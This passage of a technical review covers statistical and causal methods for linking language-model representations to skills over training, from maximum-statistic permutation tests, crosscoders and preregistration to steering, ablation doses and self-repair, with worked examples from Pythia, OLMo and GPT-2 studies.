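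Repeated runs offer a better correction for training curves. The researcher swaps whole task curves between runs, as in the permutation test for a single representation, but records the highest result among all the features for each assignment. With $x_i^{(k)}$ for the curve of feature $k$ in run $i$, and $y_{\pi(i)}$ for the task curve assigned to that run, this maximum statistic is

$$M(\pi) = \max_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r\big(x_i^{(k)},\, y_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

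A feature is significant only if its average correlation in the real pairing is higher than nearly all of these maxima.

In the earlier four-run example, the skill appeared one checkpoint after the representation in every run, and the p-value was 1/24. Now suppose the researcher had searched 24 features whose onsets fall at the same four checkpoints, but in a different order across the runs for each feature. The features cover all possible orders, so one of them has to match the skill perfectly. This holds for all 24 ways to assign the task curves to the runs, so the maximum is always 0.89 and the corrected p-value is 1.

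The maximum statistic has an advantage over Bonferroni when runs are scarce. A permutation test on nine runs can't produce a p-value below 1/362,880, which isn't small enough for 24,576 Bonferroni-corrected tests. The maximum statistic can reach a p-value of 1/120 with only five runs, however many features are searched. It also accounts for similarity between features, since 1,000 near-identical curves raise the maximum barely more than one curve does.

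The formula assumes that feature $k$ is the same feature in every run, which often isn't true of attention heads. The researcher can instead pick the best-matching head in each run, as long as they repeat the selection for every assignment of the task curves, so that it doesn't favour the real pairing over the others. With thousands of heads to choose from, however, almost any curve will closely match one of them, and the test will miss most real links.

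### Choices made after seeing the curves

A search can be large even with a single representation. Twelve layers, three types of probe, two task scores and five lags give 360 possible analyses. In the invented eight-checkpoint example, changing only the lag raised the correlation between changes from 0.03 to 0.97.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter when researchers look for the circuit behind a skill. GPT-2 small had to name the recipient in sentences about someone handing over an object. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands someone a drink, the answer is Mary. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He described each circuit in a standard statement of its size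 and most important layers.

Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) described a small one mainly in the late layers. Using the same measure of success throughout reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size by layer alone, they still disagreed 27.1% of the time. The study covers one model and one task, and circuits of a given size agreed more often than random ones. But a researcher free to choose among these analyses could report almost any location for the skill.

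The maximum statistic can correct for such choices if the search includes every combination the researcher tried. Few people keep such complete records, and holding out some runs is simpler. With ten runs, the researcher can search freely on five, then test the best candidate on the other five. The lowest possible p-value is 1/120, low enough to test up to six candidates with a Bonferroni correction. With only five runs, splitting them would leave too few in each group, so the maximum statistic is the better choice. Later checkpoints from the same run don't count as held-out data, because they share the earlier ones' peculiarities.

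Separate data can also show how many selected features pass a different kind of test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models and looks for features that are unusually active before a particular token. It uses 60% of the text to train the autoencoders, 20% to match features with tokens, and the last 20% to check whether removing a feature hurts predictions of its own token more than other predictions. Of the selected features that could be evaluated, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of equally active control features. The selection was therefore informative, but more than half of these selected features failed, some perhaps because their effects were too small to detect.

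### Features that rise together

These corrections deal with accidental matches, but they can't be used to choose between two features that both reliably follow the skill. Suppose a researcher measures features A and B at five checkpoints and tests the skill twice, with different questions each time. All the values are percentages.

| Checkpoint | Feature A | Feature B | Score, first test | Score, second test |
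|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 51 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | 30 | 26 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 82 | 70 | 74 |
| 5 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 88 |

Regression seems to offer a way to divide the credit:

$$\text{score} = c + b_A A + b_B B$$

With the first test, $b_A$ is 2 and $b_B$ is 0, so A appears to account for the skill and B appears irrelevant. With the second test, $b_A$ is 0 and $b_B$ is 2. The scores never differ by more than 4 points, which is within the margin of error for a test of 300 questions.

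Statisticians call this problem collinearity. A and B have a correlation of 0.995, so the regression has to rely on the small differences between them. The variance of each coefficient is larger than it would be for uncorrelated features by the factor

$$\frac{1}{1-r_{AB}^2}$$

The variance inflation factor is 101 here, so the standard errors are about ten times as large as they would be with uncorrelated predictors. With 10,000 features and 154 checkpoints, infinitely many sets of coefficients usually fit the task curve perfectly. Methods that favour small or sparse coefficients will pick one of these sets, but the choice reflects that preference, not evidence about the network.

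The list of features can also change from one dictionary to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries.

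Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing the features that rarely reappeared damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. As a group, the unstable features covered roughly the same region of the activations in every dictionary, which suggests that each autoencoder divides a shared region differently. When the candidates are neighbours in such a region, testing the whole region may be better than trying to identify which feature is responsible.

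To separate A from B, researchers need conditions in which the two features behave differently. Suppose A, B and the skill all appear at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, but in OLMo, A and the skill appear at 4 billion and B at 30 billion. Then B wasn't necessary for the skill to appear in OLMo, which makes it a weaker candidate in Pythia. Comparing runs with different seeds may also help, but not if A and B shift together, as the candidate and the control did in the four-run example.

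Changing the architecture or the training data also changes much else, so results from a new condition are better for ruling out a candidate than for confirming the one that remains. Comparing tasks within one model avoids this problem. If candidate A detects plural nouns and candidate B detects the end of a phrase between the subject and the verb, only A should matter in "The teachers are", while both might matter in "The teachers near the desk are".

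Sometimes more than one candidate is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes underspecification, where the evidence can't determine which explanation is correct, from overdetermination, where several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour alone. Better data can resolve underspecification, but in cases of overdetermination there is no single responsible feature to find.

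### One dictionary for several checkpoints

If researchers train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, they have to work out which features correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all of them. With $a^c(x)$ for the activations at checkpoint $c$ on token $x$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,a^c(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^c(x) = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

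The first equation combines the activations from every checkpoint into one list of feature strengths, $f(x)$, most of which $\sigma$ sets to zero. The second uses that list to reconstruct the activations at each checkpoint. A feature therefore has one strength per token but a separate direction, a column of $W^c_{\text{dec}}$, at each checkpoint. The length of this direction, the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

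In the toy robot example, suppose the feature for "east" has the decoder vector (0.1, 0) at step 500, (2, 0) at step 5,000 and (0, 2) at step 50,000. Its decoder norm rises from 0.1 to 2 and stays there. A probe frozen at step 5,000 would fail at step 50,000, but the crosscoder represents all three vectors as one feature.

Crosscoders can also make a shared feature look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces such errors to L1, a common training penalty on the total strength of the features. In its comparison of a model before and after chat training, the L1 crosscoder wrongly classified some features as specific to the chat model. The BatchTopK method, which keeps only the strongest features, largely removed the problem. Neither version distinguishes a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs.

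### Grammar features across 32 checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features for the middle layer of Pythia-160M. Some features existed before training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when the directions of most features also changed sharply. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

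Ge and colleagues checked that decoder norms track how clearly a feature is present by training probes at each checkpoint to predict when the feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm. This is good support for the method, but because the correlation is between training curves, a shared trend could account for part of it.

They then looked for the features behind several skills. One was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The teachers near the desk are". The metric $m$ was the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. For each sentence $x$ they used a version $\tilde x$ with the subject's number changed, and estimated the contribution of feature $i$ as

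$$\text{attr}_i = \big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

If a plural feature has a strength of 3 for "teachers" and 1 for "teacher", and each unit adds 0.2 to the metric, its score is 0.4. The effect per unit can change between the two strengths, so the score uses its average over ten points in that range.

Ge and colleagues ranked the features by their average score over all 32 checkpoints. Removing a few tens of the top features severely damaged performance, and on most tasks keeping only those features restored it. They conclude that the method finds "necessary and sufficient" components. Their appendix reports an exception on the task with Mary and John, where removing the top features damaged performance but keeping only those features did not restore it. They suggest that this task also depends on many other features, so "necessary" describes the top features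 better there than "sufficient".

Comparing four sentence types helped separate the candidates. Two plural-noun features ranked in the top ten for all four. A feature that marks the end of a phrase after the noun ranked in the top ten when a relative clause came between subject and verb, but not when the verb directly followed the subject. Both kinds of feature grow during training, so their curves alone would have been much less informative.

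The scores estimate how much each checkpoint uses a feature on these sentences, but they don't show that forming the feature produced the skill. Averaging the scores over checkpoints could also hide a feature that the model needed only briefly while learning, since that feature would score near zero at most checkpoints.

A feature's onset can even depend on the dictionary. Ge and colleagues found several features that respond to long repeated passages, with each feature appearing just as another disappears. The smallest dictionary had three such features and the largest had eight, although the model appeared to represent the concept continuously from step 2,000. They consider such splitting rare and found it mostly among very active features. Still, anyone comparing a feature's onset with a skill's should check whether a similar feature existed earlier.

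### Relative effects at three checkpoints

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared two or three checkpoints at a time from the 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The model's activations and its accuracy on subject–verb agreement changed markedly across the first three, and the last was the end of training. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features.

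They defined a feature's indirect effect (IE) as the change in $\log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$ when its strength is set to zero. They estimated this from gradients, much as Ge and colleagues did, because removing thousands of features one at a time would take far longer. The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, is the share of a feature's total effect that falls at each checkpoint:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

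A feature with effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 at three checkpoints has a RelIE of (0.75, 0.25, 0). In Pythia, a feature for the singular noun "woman" scored (0.55, 0.10, 0.34) at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, while a preposition feature scored (0.00, 0.01, 0.99). Features that mattered early tended to respond to particular words or parts of words, while features that mattered late tended to respond to grammatical categories. This shift continued after accuracy levelled off.

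To check the estimates, Bayazit and colleagues removed the top ten features for each task one by one and compared the ratio of the actual effects at two checkpoints with the RelIE scores. The average rank correlation was 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for scores based on decoder norms. However, the decoder-norm scores did slightly better than RelIE for OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens. So for the leading features, RelIE is a good indicator of the checkpoint at which removal does the most damage. The check doesn't show whether the gradient estimates missed other important features.

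RelIE also leaves out the size and sign of the effect. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores (0.5, 0.5), just like one that helps equally at both. The crosscoders used the L1 penalty, so some features that seem specific to one checkpoint may be shared. Because Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints around jumps in performance, new features and new skills were likely to appear in the same interval. They acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of checkpoints and that gradient methods don't strictly guarantee causation.

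Comparing languages in BLOOM helped separate general agreement features from those suited only to languages like English, which a study of English alone could not have done. By the end of training, the most important agreement features overlapped considerably among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi shared fewer, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation or brackets. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, and the top features for Hindi carried more information about the object.

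Both studies narrow thousands of features down to a few tens that the model appears to use. Neither compares repeated training runs of the same model, so they can't show whether runs in which a feature forms late also acquire the skill late. (Bayazit and colleagues used three seeds, but for the crosscoders.)

### Preregistration and inconclusive results

Preregistration means recording the analysis plan before seeing the results. For a search through training curves, the plan should fix the list of candidates, including the dictionary and its seed, and specify which runs are for searching and which are for confirmation. It should also specify the layer, checkpoints, task score, lag, method of removing the trend and rule for dating an onset. It should include rules for excluding runs, because a researcher who has already seen the curves can easily find a reason to drop a run that doesn't fit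 the hypothesis.

Mahale's study is a good example to follow. He fixed the thresholds before the main experiment and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. He logged every deviation with its date and noted whether he had already seen the result it affected. One of the seven search methods crashed every time because of an error in the published software. He reported this and left the method out instead of fixing the error.

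Researchers can still explore after committing to a plan. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) adds outcomes to its preregistration without editing the original rules, and lists the unplanned analyses separately. One of those analyses revealed an overlap between training and test data in another group's software, which no one would have anticipated when writing a plan.

The plan should also define an inconclusive result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which studies models that run their layers in a loop, required a gain of at least 8.25 points on altered mathematics problems. The gain was 6.4, and the paper recorded the result as "UNCLEAR". It called another test "unscorable" because a basic check of the method did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

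A study of repeated runs could use similar categories. Suppose it measures the average correlation between curves from the same run minus the average between curves from different runs. This difference was 0.29 in the four-run example. Suppose also that the researchers decide beforehand that a difference below 0.10 would be too small to matter.

| Result on the held-out runs | Example of a 95% interval | Verdict |
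|---|---|---|
| Whole interval above 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.40 | Supports a link specific to each run |
| Whole interval below 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.06 | No link large enough to matter |
| Interval includes 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.35 | Inconclusive |
| Probe at its ceiling, or the skill never appears | None | Unscorable |

The interval has to reflect variation between runs, not between checkpoints. An inconclusive report should give the estimate, the interval, and roughly how many more runs would settle the question. If the researchers then add those runs, they need a rule for when to stop, because testing again after each new run makes a significant result by chance more likely.

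## Testing whether a checkpoint uses the representation

A readability curve shows what a probe can extract from each checkpoint. Researchers can test whether a checkpoint uses that information by editing its activations and measuring how much the task score changes. Repeating the edit at every checkpoint gives a curve of causal effect, which they can plot beside the task score.

For ablation, the effect is the checkpoint's ordinary score minus its score with the information removed, matching the earlier definition of use. For steering, it is the steered score minus the ordinary score, because the edit should raise the score. The push also has to be towards the right answer on each item. In the toy robot example, a push towards east helps when the robot faces east and does equal harm when it faces west, so the effects of using the same push on every item would average out to zero.

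Any edit can do damage just by disturbing the network. Researchers therefore repeat the test with random edits of the same size, at the same layer and token. If the real edit has effect $e$, and the random edits have mean effect $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the comparison is

$$z = \frac{e-\mu}{\sigma}$$

An invented task with two possible answers might give these results:

| Checkpoint | Readability | Task score | Drop after removing the representation | Average drop after a random edit |
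|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 90% | 52% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 62% | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 95% | 80% | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 35 | 3 |

The representation is readable at checkpoint 2, but removing it does no more harm than a random edit until checkpoint 3.

The effect and the task score rise together here partly because an ablation can't remove a skill that the checkpoint doesn't have. Guessing scores 50%, so removing the representation could lower the score by only about 2 points at checkpoint 2, but by 40 at checkpoint 5. As a share of the score above guessing, the drop rises much more gently, from 67% to 80% to 88% over the last three checkpoints. Measuring the effect on the margin between the right answer and the competing answer also helps, because the margin can change before accuracy does.

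The right random edit depends on the test. Adding a random vector leaves the original information in place, so it is a good control for steering. Replacing the whole activation with a random vector destroys that information, so it is another ablation. When researchers remove a set of features, they can compare the effect with that of removing an equally large random set. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) makes this comparison for features that seem to detect ungrammatical sentences. Its criteria, fixed in advance, require that removing these features affect ungrammatical sentences more than removing the random set does, and that it leave grammatical sentences nearly unchanged.

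### Necessity and sufficiency

An ablation tests whether the checkpoint needs the representation to perform the task. Researchers test whether the representation is sufficient by removing everything else, or by inserting it into a network that lacks it. An attention head is sufficient but not necessary if a second head can also supply the answer on its own, and necessary but not sufficient if the answer requires both heads.

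Many components are neither. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines GPT-2 features that respond to particular names in the task with Mary and John. Removing one lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 logits when its name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Yet with fifteen such features removed, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly.

Two of the best-known causal curves come from a study of grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It saw 30% of the possible pairs. They worked out the finished network's method, which scores each candidate answer $c$ with a sum of waves:

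$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Only five frequencies mattered, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 20 modulo 113, the right answer is 7. At $c=7$, $a+b-c$ is 113, so every cosine is 1 and the total is 5 if the cosines have equal weight. At $c=8$, four of the five cosines are negative and the total is about −2.

Nanda and colleagues then measured two losses throughout training. *Restricted loss* keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits, plus a constant, so a low value means the rule is sufficient. *Excluded loss*, which they measured on the training examples, removes those five frequencies and keeps the rest. A high value means the network relies on the rule even for pairs it could have memorised.

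| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During the middle phase, the ordinary loss curves are flat while the network shifts from recalling memorised answers to applying the rule. Test loss drops only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the memorised solution. The networks didn't grok this task without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

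This is unusually strong evidence because the measures come from a detailed account of how the network calculates its answer, but they also depend on that account. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. If the network had briefly used a rule with five other frequencies, both measures would have missed it. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that they couldn't predict when the jump would happen.

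### Steering 48 Pythia checkpoints

Researchers can rarely analyze a language model this completely, so they usually steer along a probe's direction as a shortcut. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, September 2026) did this for six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. One of its four task families tested only a contrast between answer formats, and the others added distracting cues, a learned preference for the wrong answer, or interference from related patterns.

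The probes were nearly perfect from the first checkpoint, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Xun added the probe's direction $\hat w$ to the activations,

$$a \leftarrow a + \lambda \hat w$$

and measured the change in the right answer's margin over its strongest rival. Random directions of the same length gave the comparison. Across the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, $z$ was between −2 and 2 in 43. Four of the other five were negative, all at steps 1,000 or 2,000, so the push made the answers worse. The only significant improvement was in the 12B model at step 8,000, with a $z$ of 2.49, and it had gone by step 16,000.

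Xun concludes that representations become readable long before they become causal, and that larger models don't close the gap. But the preregistered analysis tested whether the onset of control shifts with model size and whether it follows a consistent trend over training, and both results were indeterminate. A repeat on two OLMo 2 models supported Xun's conclusion, but only weakly under rules set in advance.

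If steering never had any effect, about two of the 48 results would still pass the threshold of 2 by chance. That easily covers the isolated improvement. The early harm is harder to dismiss, because all twelve results at the first two checkpoints are negative, including those too small to count as significant. After that, 21 of 36 are positive and the average $z$ is 0.27, which is compatible with no effect or a small helpful one. (Nobody planned this split in advance, and neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent.)

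The larger models also gave noisier measurements. Xun's noise floor, the median size of a random edit's effect, rose from 0.004 logits in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. The largest effect of a unit push in the study was 0.016 logits. Xun describes this as at or below the floor for the three largest models, but that is true only of the 6.9B and 12B models, because the 2.8B model's floor is 0.012. If random effects in the 12B model are roughly normal around zero, a real effect would need to reach about 0.1 logits to stand out. For the 12B result at step 8,000 to stand out, random edits at that checkpoint must have varied much less than usual or had a nonzero average.

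Xun's explanation for the weak steering is also doubtful. In the 12B model, the typical size of the activations along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. Xun divides the effect of a unit push by this size, finds a ratio of at most about 0.1% at the end of training, and infers that later layers use the representation less and less. But if later layers respond linearly to the direction, the representation's contribution is the effect per unit multiplied by the size. With a constant effect per unit, the 57-fold growth in size would increase the contribution 57-fold and reduce Xun's ratio by the same factor. The falling ratio is therefore not evidence that later layers use the representation less, although its contribution is still only about 0.005 logits.

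The best reason for caution is that the models learned the tasks. By the end of training, the 2.8B model's output separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Some internal information must produce that output, yet steering the final checkpoint also had no detectable effect ($z=-0.56$). If steering finds nothing in a checkpoint that clearly has the skill, it can't show when earlier checkpoints began to use the representation.

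Steering along a single direction at a single layer can miss a representation that the model uses. In a small example, the activation is $(d+n,\ n)$, where $d$ is 3 for east and −3 for west, and $n$ is unrelated variation. The direction $(1,-1)$ cancels $n$ and reads $d$ perfectly, so a probe will find it. The model computes its margin for "east" by adding the two numbers, which gives $d+2n$. Steering along $(1,-1)$ adds to one number what it subtracts from the other, so the margin doesn't change. Replacing an east-facing input's activation with one from a west-facing input with the same $n$ changes the margin by −6, which shows that the model does use the robot's direction.

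Xun replies that the simple edit makes checkpoints comparable, and that if it does nothing, anyone who claims early control has to explain why a more elaborate method would succeed. The effect also stayed flat over the range of strengths tested, so a stronger edit of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. These are fair points about steering with probes, and they support the narrower conclusion that a direction good for reading a variable may be useless for changing the answer.

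### How little of an activation the predictions need

Researchers can choose components by their effect on the model's behaviour rather than rely on a probe's direction. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues did this in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026), which covers seven language models, at eight checkpoints and six layers of each. They used four standard methods to split the activations into components and gave each component a weight between 0 and 1. They then rebuilt the activations from the weighted components and ran the rest of the model on 3,000 new sequences.

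A penalty on the total weight encouraged the procedure to keep as little as possible. What it kept depended on what the rebuilt activations had to preserve:

| Target | Share of the budget kept | Loss of accuracy | Error in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 73.0% | 0.37 points | 0.215 |
| Predictions made through a fitted shortcut to the output layer | 83.4% | 0.47 points | 0.270 |
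| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 points | 0.959 |

Replacing every activation with the average would give an error of 1. The weights chosen for behaviour therefore lost nearly all the variation in the activations, but accuracy fell by less than one point. Much of what a probe could read from these activations evidently has little influence on the next token.

The contrast between 6.6% and 73% is less exact than it looks, because the study used the same penalty for all the targets even though it measured error in the activations and change in the predictions on different scales. The smaller set also changed the predictions more. Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that scaling may contribute to the gap, but they don't estimate how much each target would need at equal accuracy.

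Despite its title, the study doesn't date the onset of any concept. The components it selects can differ from one checkpoint to the next, and they are selected to preserve the model's predictions in general, not a particular skill. As training progressed, the selected components preserved predictions less well in the Pythia models but better in one of the EuroBERT models. Early predictions may be easier to preserve because they depend less on context, but one run per model isn't enough to settle this. The method would work for a single skill if researchers selected components to preserve the model's score on that skill.

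### An activation that hurts early and helps later

A causal curve should show the direction of an effect as well as its size. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) investigated Pythia-160M's early dip below chance on the task with Mary and John. At step 2,000, the model usually picks John, whom the sentence mentions twice, over Mary, whom it mentions once. It is correct only 31.7% of the time, although its loss on ordinary text is still falling.

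They replaced the activations at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with activations from a sentence that had a different name in that position. In a separate test, they used random vectors of the same length as the replacements.

| | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for Mary over John, unedited | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| Change after patching from another sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
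| Change after random replacement | +0.920 | −4.126 |

The same edit helps at step 2,000 and does great harm at the end of training. Random vectors work as well as real ones, so the effect comes from destroying what was there rather than from bringing in another name. Edits at three other positions also had large effects, but none changed sign. RelIE ignores the sign of an effect, so it would record the patching results as 0.19 and 0.81 and hide the reversal.

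Dahiya and Blondin traced the early harm to 21 of the model's 144 attention heads. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on others. Replacing each head's output with its average over sentences without a repeated name improved the margin by 0.804. They also built 200 control sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention and output. On the prompts used for this comparison, the chosen heads improved the margin by 1.092 and the best control set by only 0.056. But in a separately trained copy of the model, the best control set improved the margin by 0.316, almost as much as the chosen heads, which improved it by 0.319.

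Dahiya and Blondin also changed only the information that the heads read at the first mention of John. The heads then began to support the substituted name. So the heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence, and early in training this copying favours the wrong name.

In the same study, a linear classifier could tell from the activations whether a name was a repeat, but the direction it read didn't cause the wrong answers. If it had, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, removing it at increasing strengths lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 23.0%, while removing random directions made little difference.

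Another head in the finished model lowers the score of the repeated name. It gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000 and 85% by step 3,000. Replacing its output at the end of training cut the margin by 2.66 logits, but the model still chose correctly 78% of the time.

To test sufficiency, Dahiya and Blondin copied only the head's final weights into the model at step 2,000. The margin rose from −0.753 to 0.849, which closed 35% of the gap to the finished model. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 40% in Pythia-1B. Copying eight randomly chosen heads at once closed at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's output by sixteen left the 160M model well below chance, so the head had to learn a different computation rather than just strengthen the old one.

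Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two GPT-2 runs, in OLMo, and in a task about which year could end a war, so the reversal isn't limited to one task or model family. The 410M model was already above chance on the war task when the edit helped it, which shows that an activation can hurt performance even when the task curve shows no problem.

### Edits outside the normal range

Each of these tests puts the network in a state it might never reach by itself. Sharkey and colleagues warn that such edits can take a model off its training distribution and make it behave unusually. The score may then drop because of this unusual behaviour rather than because information is missing.

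Setting an activation to zero seems neutral but often isn't. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure edits on a scale set by pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable of interest. If an activation has the value $a$ on one input and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing it with $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 keeps the input's own value, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the partner's value. (This $\lambda$ is not the steering strength above.) Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for a true statement, well past the value for a false one. For a false statement it is a dose of +2, which *strengthens* the signal that the statement is false. A researcher who averaged the two effects could easily conclude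 that the neuron does nothing.

The problem is worse for a curve over training, because the normal range changes. In Xun's 12B model, a push of one unit was about 26 times the typical size of the activations along the probe direction at step 1,000, and less than half the typical size at the end. This may partly explain the early harm. Random pushes of the same length weren't necessarily as far outside the normal range, since activations vary more along some directions than others.

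Researchers can reduce the problem by setting the dose separately at each checkpoint and keeping it between −1 and 1. They can also patch from real inputs, as Dahiya and Blondin did, though a real activation placed in the wrong sentence may still be an unusual combination. This objection applies more to the behavioural test by Bernas and colleagues than to most, because its rebuilt activations were so far from the originals. But edits that leave the predictions almost intact are less worrying than edits that ruin them, since confusion is unlikely to explain a right answer.

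### Backups and counterweights

Other parts of a network can make up for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

Self-repair can distort a causal curve. Suppose a head adds 0.5 logits at each of two checkpoints, but self-repair develops between them. The measured effect falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the model appears to rely less on the head even though the head still adds 0.5.

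One remedy is to remove several components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over in the task with Mary and John when the three main heads are removed. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the other heads (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

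Ahmad and colleagues argue that much self-repair isn't a response to damage. In four language models, they varied the strength of their intervention on the neurons that carry most of a true-or-false judgement, and measured how later components responded. If backups switch on only in response to damage, their contribution should stay level and then jump. Instead, it changed almost linearly for 68 of the 81 components tested, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons even in the undamaged model. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights.

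In the 0.5-logit example, a counterweight would always subtract 0.3, so the head's net contribution was already 0.2 before the ablation. The ablation then correctly measures the head's net effect on the whole network but understates its direct effect. With a true backup, the network uses the head but can compensate when it is removed. Plotting the head's direct contribution beside the ablation effect shows when the two differ, and trying several doses helps to tell which explanation fits. The straight line holds only within the normal range of activations, so large edits can't distinguish the two explanations.

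### Use now and use during learning

Even a reliable causal curve measures how each checkpoint performs the task, not how the network learned it.

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) followed a neuron in Pythia-70M that responds to German text. By checkpoint 13, around step 3,000, the neuron distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But replacing its activation with its average on English text raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100, around step 90,000.

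They also studied common three-token German sequences. The model learned to complete them around checkpoint 10, when removing the neuron made almost no difference. Its predictions hardly improved after that, but they came to depend on the neuron, and by the end of training removing it more than doubled the loss. Quirke and colleagues chose sequences for which the finished model needs the neuron, so this growing dependence isn't typical of German text. They suggest that the neuron keeps the parts of the network that recognise these sequences from responding to other languages.

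So although the finished model needs the neuron to complete these sequences, the neuron's role in completing them can't have produced the skill.

At some point in training, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85, but most lost this ability within a few checkpoints. Removing them one at a time usually had no noticeable effect on the loss. They may have been useless by-products of early learning, or they may have been redundant with one another, in which case removing them singly would reveal little. They may also have helped the model learn something later, which no test on a saved checkpoint can detect.

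Copying a finished head into an early checkpoint comes closer to a test of development, because it shows that what the head learned could improve the early network. But the experiment skips the training in between. Dahiya and Blondin say they don't know why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once the model has learned to copy names, or the order may come from the training data. To find out, they write, researchers would have to alter how copying develops, by changing the data or intervening during training, and measure the effect on suppression.

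## Changing the representation during training

An experiment on development has to change the network while it is still learning. Researchers take a checkpoint from before the skill appears and continue training two copies of it, suppressing or encouraging the representation in one. They later compare how well the two copies perform the task. Barez and colleagues call this a forked-run experiment. With suppression, it estimates both terms in the earlier definition of developmental cause, which are the score from an ordinary run and the score from a run in which the representation cannot form.

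Such experiments take a lot of compute because every comparison requires more training. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which examines how a network's history affects its later learning, notes that "true causal contrasts remain uncommon".

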